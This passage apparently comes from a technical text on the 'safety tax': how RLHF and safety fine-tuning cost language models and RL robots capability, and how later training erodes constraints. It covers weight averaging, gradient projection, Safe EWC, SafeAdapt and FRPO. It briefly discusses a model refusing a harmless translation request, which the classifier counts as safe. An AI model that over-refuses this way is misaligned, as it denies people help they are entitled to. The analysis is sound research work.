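Suppose fine-tuning has overshot in our two-weight network, so that the robot takes the fast route on 5% of trips and succeeds in room B with probability 0.41. Averaging with $\alpha = 0.64$ brings use of the fast route back to 25%, exactly on budget, and success in room B back to 0.63. Averaging cannot do better, because it only moves the weights back along the straight line they followed. If fine-tuning had stopped exactly on budget, any averaging would have put the robot over budget again.

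Lin and colleagues divided the 26 layers of their model into three parts and averaged one part at a time. Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, so the RLHF model had not reached the best possible trade-off between them, and some of its capability loss was avoidable.

Their explanation is that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, any of which may fail on a given input. Averaging the models combines their features, which are less likely to all fail on the same input. This helps most when two tasks can use the same features. Early layers represent things like word meanings, which are useful for almost every task. The proof covers a much simpler classifier, so the explanation is plausible but unproven for language models.

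They then chose a separate $\alpha$ for each part to maximise reward while keeping the mean fixed. The table shows the effect on two public chat models with about 7 billion weights. The win rate is against GPT-4's answers, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Win rate | Reading (F1) | Common sense | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3% | 36.6 |
| After averaging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6% | 37.2 |
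| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3% | 38.1 |
| After averaging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4% | 38.7 |

Every score rose, most only slightly, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some capability is still lost. The table does not include harmfulness. Averaging moves a model back towards a reference model that may exceed the limit on harmful answers, so engineers would have to measure harmfulness again afterwards.

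### Reasoning models and two kinds of safety data

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so they can lose more capability if safety training changes how they reason. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss in three open models with 32 billion weights each. (This is not the Huang from the drawer experiment.) Other teams had built all three by training the same ordinary chat model to reason, using different data for each.

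They fine-tuned each model on one of two sets of 1,000 harmful questions:

- In *DirectRefusal*, every chain of thought is the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.
- In *SafeChain*, the chain of thought is long and specific to the question, and then the model declines.

The table shows results for s1.1-32B on a maths competition (AIME24), doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA) and 500 other maths problems (MATH500). An automatic classifier judged whether the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful questions were harmful. All figures are percentages.

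| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but cut average accuracy by 31 points. The model then scored lower on all three tests than the chat model that had not been trained to reason. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left nearly a third of the answers harmful.

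The pattern varied between models. The next table gives accuracy on GPQA, with the share of harmful answers in brackets.

| Safety data | s1.1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | LIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 (60.4) | 55.6 (50.7) | 49.5 (29.5) |
| DirectRefusal | 35.4 (0.8) | 40.4 (6.3) | 34.8 (1.2) |
| SafeChain | 51.5 (30.8) | 54.5 (42.1) | 41.4 (30.5) |

#### A real conflict or a bad lesson?

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this sequence of training stages. Under their training recipe, both data sets damaged reasoning, but this does not show that a safer model must reason worse, since no problem in the three tests requires a harmful answer.

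The clearest counterexample is LIMO with SafeChain, which lost 8 points of accuracy without producing fewer harmful answers, so greater safety cannot explain the loss. This evidence is a little noisy. Judging by the percentages, the test appears to have had 198 questions, which makes 8 points about 1.6 standard errors. The DirectRefusal losses are far too large to be noise.

The style of the data is a likely cause. All 1,000 examples in DirectRefusal contain the same six-word thought, so the model never sees a question that needs longer thought. It may learn to think briefly about everything, which would hurt most on problems that need many steps. A simple control would be to train on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts. If accuracy fell as far, the refusals would not be the cause. Huang and colleagues did not run this control or report how long the models reasoned on the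 maths problems.

Length cannot be the whole explanation, however. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance between safety and accuracy. A short thought that still depends on the question may reduce capability much less than a fixed sentence does.

The source of the training data may also matter. DeepSeek-R1-Distill lost only one point when trained on SafeChain, whose reasoning came from another DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues suggest that familiar data cause less damage, which fits the earlier finding that models forget less when they learn from their own outputs. But harmful answers fell by only 9 points, so the smaller loss could instead reflect a smaller change in behaviour.

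The recipe itself was likely to cause forgetting because it trained all the weights by imitation, without the on-policy learning and LoRA that protected old skills in Hu, Shim and colleagues' robot experiments. DeepSeek's developers used reinforcement learning for their own safety stage and said it also refined the model's reasoning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to reinforcement learning. *SAVeR²* uses reinforcement learning with a short supervised warm-up, questions of moderate difficulty and rewards that a program can check.

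Their harm score may also count some over-refusal as safety. One of their example prompts asks for "the f word in Spanish". The classifier marked the correct translation as offensive and the DirectRefusal model's refusal as harmless, although a language student could reasonably want the answer. Because the score treats such refusals as improvements, measuring how many harmless requests the model now declines would require a separate set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

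The models in these studies of RLHF and safety training had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and the newest dates from early 2025. Models released in 2026 may lose a different amount of capability.

### Removing the part of the gradient that does damage

If safety training damages other abilities because the two share weights, we can try to remove the shared part of each update. *Gradient projection* does this. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the weight changes to which general abilities are sensitive. The method replaces the safety gradient $g$ with

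$$g' = g - UU^\top g,$$

which has no component along any of those directions.

In the two-room network, the safety gradient points along $(1, 1)$, and success in room B depends only on movement along $(0, 1)$. Projection leaves $(1, 0)$, so training lowers only $\theta_1$. The robot meets its budget and success in room B stays at 0.90, the same result as with replay or with EWC measured in room B.

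*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) applies this to language models, defining the protected directions with gradients that represent general ability. According to the paper, existing remedies shrink the whole update or penalise departures from the reference, which reduces the damage but does not remove the component that causes it. The paper reports a better balance between safety and ability than standard baselines across several models and types of training.

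*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) protects the outputs of individual layers during reinforcement learning. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $k$ by a weight matrix $W$. The researchers run general text through the original model and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $K$. They then project each safety update $\Delta W$ so that $\Delta W K = 0$, which gives

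$$(W + \Delta W)K = WK.$$

The layer's outputs stay the same for general text but can change for harmful prompts. For example, if the layer's input is always $(1, 0)$ for general text but $(1, 1)$ for harmful prompts, the method changes only the second column of $W$, which is multiplied by zero for general text.

A large and varied sample of real text will probably use every direction to some extent, so projection has to treat the least-used directions as empty, which makes its protection approximate. A small sample leaves more directions free, but projection then doesn't protect abilities missing from the sample, so it has the same coverage problem as replay.

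Projection can also block the safety training. If the choice of route in room A depended only on $\theta_2$, the projected gradient would be zero and the robot could never meet its budget. The conflict would be real in this network, but a network with another weight for room A would not have it. With partial overlap, projection only slows the change. In our example, moving the weights by a small multiple of $(1, 0)$ lowers room A's logit half as much as moving them by the same multiple of $(1, 1)$.

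Related methods apply the same idea to weights and activations. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training. *DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) projects changes to the model's internal activations instead of its training gradients, restricting them to directions associated with harmful content. Both methods depend on harmful and harmless requests using different parts of the network, so they are most likely to fail when a harmless request closely resembles a harmful one. These harmless requests are also the most prone to over-refusal.

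## When the constraint itself is forgotten

Later training can damage safety in the same way that safety training can damage unrelated abilities. Suppose the delivery robot meets its budget in room A, but its success in room B has fallen to 0.63, as in the two-weight network. The engineers then train it on trips across room B until success there is back at 0.90. This raises room B's logit from 0.55 to 2.20 by increasing the shared weight $\theta_2$ by 1.65, which also raises the logit of the fast route in room A from −1.10 to 0.55. The robot now takes the fast route on 63% of trips across room A, at an expected cost of 0.25, two and a half times the budget.

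Success in room A also rises, from 0.775 to 0.89, so an engineer who tracked only success would think the repair had helped in both rooms.

### Keeping abilities and constraints

Coursey and colleagues define *safe continual reinforcement learning* as training on a sequence of tasks while keeping both the abilities and the constraints from earlier ones. In slightly simplified form, a policy that is learning task $\tau$ has to solve

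$$\max_\pi J_R^{(\tau)}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} J_R^{(\kappa)}(\pi) \ge J_R^{(\kappa)}(\pi^*_\kappa) - \varepsilon & \text{for every earlier task } \kappa, \\ J_C^{(\kappa)}(\pi) \le d^{(\kappa)} & \text{for every earlier task } \kappa \text{ and for } \tau. \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi^*_\kappa$ is the best policy from when the robot trained on task $\kappa$, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of forgetting the engineers tolerate. The original definition is stricter because both conditions must hold from every starting state, not just on average.

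The delivery robot has now failed both conditions in turn, although lowering only $\theta_1$ would have satisfied them both.

If the owner tightens the budget for a task the robot already knows, the first condition needs a new baseline. In room A, for example, no policy within the new budget can match the original robot's success. Engineers therefore have to compare later policies with the best return under the new budget, or no policy there could meet both conditions.

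EWC, the penalty on changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks, only partly solves the robot's problem. Both weights have a Fisher value of $0.25 \times 0.75 \approx 0.19$ when measured in room A after the constraint took effect. Training in room B pushes $\theta_2$ up and the penalty pulls it back, so the robot gives up some success in room B to limit the violation in room A. Lowering $\theta_1$ to compensate would avoid this compromise, but nothing moves $\theta_1$, because room B does not depend on it and EWC's diagonal penalty treats each weight separately. Replaying trips across room A with their safety costs would lower $\theta_1$ as $\theta_2$ rose.

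### A simulated robot that loses its legs

*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) measures both kinds of forgetting on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward and incurs a safety cost when it exceeds a speed limit. Every million training steps, the robot lost its front or back leg or regained the missing one. Over eight million steps, it trained four times with both legs, twice without the front leg and twice without the back leg. The paper uses such drastic damage because a single policy could cope with milder changes, such as different friction, so those changes would not test forgetting.

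They compared CPO, PPO with EWC, and their own *Safe EWC*. PPO with EWC ignores the safety cost $c$. Safe EWC is the same algorithm with the reward $r$ replaced by $r - \beta c$, where $\beta = 5$. Forgetting is the percentage drop in reward between the end of the robot's previous visit to a condition and its return to that condition.

| Method | Forgetting, both legs | Forgetting, no back leg | Forgetting, no front leg | Safety cost, both legs | Final reward, both legs |
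|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 46.6% | 67.9% | 108% | 787 | 2,034 |
| PPO with EWC | 26.1% | 71.8% | 30.8% | 25,044 | 4,690 |
| Safe EWC | 19.6% | 62.3% | 36.2% | 680 | 2,693 |

A figure above 100% means the robot's reward was negative when it returned. PPO with EWC forgot less than CPO in two of the three conditions, but its safety cost with both legs was over 30 times as high. Safe EWC had a low safety cost and relatively little forgetting.

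Each figure is an average over only five training runs, and the results varied widely between runs. For the robot with both legs, the gap between CPO and Safe EWC is about 2.4 standard errors. The gap between the two EWC methods is less than one standard error, so there is no good evidence that adding the safety penalty reduced forgetting. With all three methods, the policy lost most of what it had learned about running without a back leg.

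Safe EWC subtracts cost from reward at a fixed rate, an approach that failed in room A and on the circle task. It works here because the reward is roughly the robot's speed and the penalty for each step above the limit is 5. The robot would have to exceed the limit by more than 5 metres per second to gain from speeding, so it does best by running just below the limit.

Results for the Ant, a four-legged robot that loses two legs at a time, show that a forgetting score can be misleading. On the task where the Ant has all its legs, CPO's forgetting score was 15.1%, compared with −402% for PPO with EWC and −507% for Safe EWC. The EWC scores were negative because both methods learned slowly. They had barely learned the task on their early visits, so their reward was higher when they returned to it than when they had left. CPO learned sooner, so it had more reward to lose. By the end, CPO and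 Safe EWC had almost the same reward, 2,901 and 2,881.

### Arm tasks beside a coffee mug

In their 2026 study, Coursey and colleagues tested more methods and added a simulated arm that trains for two million steps each on closing a tap, pushing a button and closing a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target, and the safety cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, or 90 if the mug has fallen over.

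One new method, *Cost-Fisher EWC*, changes how EWC decides which weights to protect. It divides each sample's contribution to the Fisher information by one plus its safety cost $c_n$:

$$F_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{1 + c_n}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \ln \pi(a_n \mid s_n)\right)^2.$$

The method keeps full protection on the weights behind safe actions and makes those behind unsafe actions easier to change. But it trains only on the task reward, so nothing pushes those weights toward safer behavior.

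The table shows averages over the three arm tasks and five training runs. The forgetting score is the drop in success between visits, divided by how much success had improved during training.

| Method | Success | Forgetting score | Total safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.89 | 0.44 | 112,000 |
| CPO | 0.85 | 0.56 | 69,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.12 | 0.03 | 56,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 0.01 | −0.62 | 18,000 |
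| PPO with EWC | 0.88 | 0.37 | 130,000 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 0.79 | 0.51 | 126,000 |
| Safe EWC | 0.14 | 0.07 | 25,000 |

The three methods that hardly learned the tasks are among the four with the lowest forgetting scores. With PID control, success changed by at most one percentage point between visits, but the score was −0.62 because this change was divided by an almost equally small improvement. A policy that never learned a task has nothing to forget, so a forgetting score is hard to interpret without the success rate.

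Coursey and colleagues conclude that Safe EWC offered the most favourable trade-off between success, forgetting and safety. That is hard to accept when the arm completes only 14% of its tasks. The ranking of methods by cost is also uncertain because the costs varied widely. PPO's cost had a standard deviation of 246,000, more than twice its average.

Part of the lost success was probably avoidable, because an arm can push the button reliably while rarely disturbing the mug. Plain PPO succeeded every time on the button task, with a total cost of about 4,300. The PID version had a similar cost, 4,800, but succeeded only 3% of the time. PPO-Lagrangian succeeded 28% of the time, with a cost of 122,000.

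The scale of the cost may explain why the penalties did so much harm. Coursey and colleagues originally chose $\beta = 5$ for a cost of 0 or 1 per step. With a cost of up to 90, the same $\beta$ subtracts up to 450 per step. They also gave the constrained methods a cost limit of 25, reasoning that a tilt of 25 degrees was acceptable. These methods usually apply the limit to the total over an episode. Over the arm's 500 steps, a total of 25 allows an average tilt of only 0.05 degrees, and a fallen mug exceeds the whole limit in one step. CPO had the same limit but a higher average cost than either Lagrangian method, so it may have kept its success partly by failing to enforce the limit.

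#### Does EWC help?

The same study repeated the half-cheetah experiment with all these methods. For the robot with both legs, the share that each method forgot is the average drop in reward divided by the average final reward.

| Method | Share of reward forgotten | Final reward | Total safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 15% | 3,892 | 20,007 |
| CPO | 39% | 2,076 | 832 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12% | 2,328 | 1,611 |
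| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 12% | 2,311 | 1,075 |
| PPO with EWC | 19% | 3,599 | 17,594 |
| Safe EWC | 15% | 2,450 | 433 |

The two Lagrangian methods forgot least, although neither has any mechanism for retaining old behaviour, so CPO's heavy forgetting in the 2025 study does not extend to constrained methods in general. PPO with EWC forgot slightly more than PPO alone, but the difference was well within the noise, so it's unclear how much EWC contributed to Safe EWC's results. Cost-Fisher EWC and PPO with EWC had nearly the same safety cost, about 17,000.

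A replay method had the lowest forgetting score across the three conditions, but its average reward was 505, compared with 2,079 for PPO. The replay method mixed old experience into PPO's updates without the imitation term that such methods often include. Its low reward is therefore weak evidence against behavioural cloning, which worked well in Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost penalty directly to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The reported reward, forgetting and cost matched those of PPO with EWC to the last digit. They suggest the penalty was too weak compared with the other loss terms. A simpler explanation is that a recorded cost is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss does not change the gradient. To influence the policy, the cost has to enter the advantages, as it does in Safe EWC and the Lagrangian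 methods.

### Violations after a change of task

The rule about the mug stayed the same, yet CPO's safety cost jumped when the arm switched from the tap to the button, and again on the arm's second visit to the button. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but completed far fewer tasks.

A jump in cost after a change does not always mean that a policy has forgotten the constraint. A half-cheetah that regains a leg may exceed the speed limit because the same movements now carry it faster. The second visit to the button is stronger evidence of forgetting, because the arm had already trained on that task with the mug there. The direct test is to return the new policy to an earlier task before any retraining and compare its safety cost with the old policy's:

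$$F_C = J_C^{(\kappa)}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J_C^{(\kappa)}(\pi_\kappa).$$

For the delivery robot after retraining in room B, $F_C$ in room A is $0.25 - 0.10 = 0.15$.

In both studies the robot's body or task changed while the safety limit stayed the same, and every policy learned from scratch, so neither study measures how much ability a trained policy loses when it must satisfy a new limit. Their results are more relevant to training that takes place after a policy already satisfies a constraint. Engineers need to retest the policy after every such round, even if the round has nothing to do with safety.

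### Moving from simulation to a real arm

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation for a robot arm that had to reach a target without turning either of two joints too far. They then continued training on the real arm with a safety limit one-tenth as high.

The method uses a band around the cost limit. Above the band, updates follow only the cost gradient, and below it only the reward gradient. Inside the band, updates combine the two. If the gradients conflict, the method first removes the part of each that opposes the other. EWC then keeps the weights near those of the simulation-trained policy, using Fisher values from simulated episodes.

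In simulation, the researchers trained the arm to reach four targets while randomly varying the stiffness of its joints and adding noise to its observations. They trained the real arm on one target at a time, with ten updates of ten episodes each. They compared four versions of this training, using the safety objective, EWC, both or neither.

Without the safety objective, the arm learned to move faster, overshot the target and hit its joint limits, even when EWC kept its weights close to the old ones. With the safety objective, the average cost fell to the tighter limit, but the arm moved more slowly near some targets or avoided approaching them. At least one target was close to a joint limit, so some of the lost performance may have been unavoidable.

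EWC helped the arm keep its general skill. With safety training alone, the policy adapted quickly to the current target but did worse on the other three. With both safety training and EWC, its combined score for reward and safety was similar on all four targets, and only this version improved on the original policy across the whole set. However, it took longer to become safe when the original policy was doing badly, because EWC anchored it to an unsafe reference.

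In a harder task, the arm had to grasp a box without hitting its stand. After 100 episodes with the box in one position, the real arm's success rate rose from 20% to 60%, and its average safety cost fell to zero. Every reported success rate is a multiple of 20%, which would fit one test per training run. In that case, the improvement is from one successful grasp in five to three in five. Josifovski and colleagues did not report results with the box elsewhere, so the grasping experiment does not measure forgetting. Moving to a real arm also changed both the dynamics and the safety limit, so their effects are hard to separate.

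### A certified region of weights

EWC penalizes changes that break an earlier constraint, but a strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) instead computes a region of weights in which every policy is safe on the old task, and keeps later training inside it.

The method starts by listing every state in which some action could lead directly to a violation, along with the safe actions in that state. It then looks for the largest box around the current weights,

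$$\theta_i^{\text{old}} - \alpha_i \;\le\; \theta_i \;\le\; \theta_i^{\text{old}} + \alpha_i,$$

in which the policy's most probable action is safe in every listed state. Checking each policy in the box would be impossible, so the method passes ranges of weights through the network and computes a range for each output. These ranges can be wider than necessary, which makes the box smaller than it could be but never unsafe.

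The check uses the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has $m$ safe actions and their total probability is above $m/(m+1)$, at least one of them has a probability above $1/(m+1)$. The unsafe actions together have a probability below $1/(m+1)$, so the most probable action must be safe. A total above 0.5 would not be enough. If two safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and an unsafe one has 0.39, the safe actions total 0.61, but the most probable action is unsafe.

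If an update during later training moves a weight outside the box, the method moves it back to the nearest edge. The guarantee therefore holds after every update, regardless of the new task's reward.

In the two-weight network, suppose the robot always takes its most probable action. Once the robot meets its budget, the fast route's logit in room A is −1.10, so it always takes the slow route there. This holds while the logit stays below zero, which requires $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 < 1.10$. The largest such box lets each weight move just under 0.55 either way. Retraining in room B can then raise $\theta_2$ by at most 0.55, bringing success there to 0.75. Raising $\theta_2$ by 1.65 and lowering $\theta_1$ by the same amount would restore success to 0.90 and be just as safe, but that solution is outside the box.

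#### Grid-world results

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. It learned a four-by-four layout and then trained on another layout. The table gives its average results on the first layout after it had trained on the second.

| Later training | Dangerous states with a safe action | Safe episodes | Reward |
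|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without protection | 88% | 10% | 0.00 |
| PPO with EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

All three methods reached the goal every time on the new layout, so the guarantee did not reduce performance there. EWC chose safe actions in 94% of the dangerous states, but 40% of its episodes were unsafe, because a single mistake on the agent's usual path can land it in a hole.

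On an eight-by-eight grid, SafeAdapt remained safe but reached the goal in only 88% of runs on each layout. The other methods always reached the goal on the new layout and never on the old one. (An average of 0.88 fits seven successes in eight runs, although the paper states that it used ten.)

The guarantee doesn't protect the agent's performance on the original task, only its compliance with the old constraint. In another game, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. After later training with SafeAdapt, it still avoided the poisoned apples in the original game, but its reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91. Unprotected PPO earned the same reward and also collected no poisoned apples, though it would have chosen an unsafe action in some states it did not visit. SafeAdapt therefore met only one of Coursey and colleagues' two conditions.

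Anisimov and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions because their method has to list every dangerous state. A robot that uses camera images or continuous joint angles has too many states to list. They also assume that the policy always takes its most probable action, so the guarantee does not cover a policy that samples actions at random. The starting policy must also be safe already, because otherwise no safe box exists around it. SafeAdapt can therefore preserve a constraint that a policy has already learned, but cannot impose a new one.

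A filter that corrects unsafe actions can keep a robot safe without these assumptions about the policy's weights. Anisimov and colleagues point out that the filter may hide forgetting instead of preventing it. The robot behaves safely while the filter works, so people may not notice that the underlying policy has become unsafe.

### Language models that keep their safety training

Huang, Hu and colleagues took models that could already reason and trained them to refuse harmful requests, which weakened their reasoning. When the stages are reversed, safety can suffer instead. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* reports training five language models for safety and then fine-tuning them on school maths problems, using different learning rates and training lengths, with and without LoRA.

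Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as training on maths problems increased the models' per-token KL divergence from their starting point, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at a divergence of about 0.3. Larger models lost less. None of the maths problems called for a harmful answer, so the drop in safety was due to forgetting. These results don't show which training order is better overall, because the two papers used different models and data.

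Most remedies, such as replaying safety examples or penalising changes to the weights, have to be applied by whoever fine-tunes the model later. A developer who releases a model cannot make other people use them. The paper's proposed method, *Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization* (FRPO), therefore changes the original safety training so that its effects survive ordinary fine-tuning.

FRPO maximises the reward of the worst policy that later training might produce:

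$$\max_\pi \; \min_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim Q}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, \pi)\big] \le \rho,$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $Q$ the later policy and $\rho$ the distance that it may move. The full objective also has the usual penalty for moving away from the model before safety training.

Suppose two models have an average safety score of 0.9. One scores 0.9 on every answer, while the other scores 1 on nine answers in ten and 0 on the tenth. With $\rho = 0.1$, later training cannot lower the consistent model's average, because a finite KL divergence only allows $Q$ to change the probabilities of answers the model already gives. The other model's average can fall to about 0.74, since $Q$ can make its bad answers more likely. The ordinary training objective rates the two models equally, but FRPO's objective rates the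 consistent one higher.

The worst $Q$ multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{-r/\tau}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives

$$-\tau\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\tau}\big]\Big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\tau},$$

leaving out a constant. The approximation holds for large $\tau$. A smaller $\tau$ makes training more cautious by penalising variation in the reward more heavily. As $\tau$ grows, the objective approaches the ordinary average.

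The model generates several answers to each prompt, and FRPO gives more weight to those with lower rewards. If four answers have rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 and $\tau = 0.5$, the answer with reward 0 receives 71% of the weight, compared with 25% in an ordinary average. FRPO needs no more computation than group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that compares each answer with the average for its prompt.

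The paper reports that FRPO substantially reduced the loss of safety across several models and types of later fine-tuning, without reducing performance on the new task. The method also helps preserve other abilities. Among models trained on maths and then on writing code, those trained with FRPO kept 22% higher accuracy on a maths benchmark than those trained with GRPO.

The mathematics gives a reason to expect this improvement but no useful guarantee. A divergence of 0.3 per token adds up to 30 over a 100-token answer, which is enough to make an answer certain even if its original probability was $e^{-30}$, about one in ten trillion. The worst policy within that distance could be extremely harmful, so the researchers tune $\tau$ instead of calculating it from $\rho$.

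FRPO also assumes that the later model stays close to the original on the prompts used for safety training. Someone who fine-tunes on maths usually limits or measures the change only on maths problems, and the model's responses to harmful requests may change much more.
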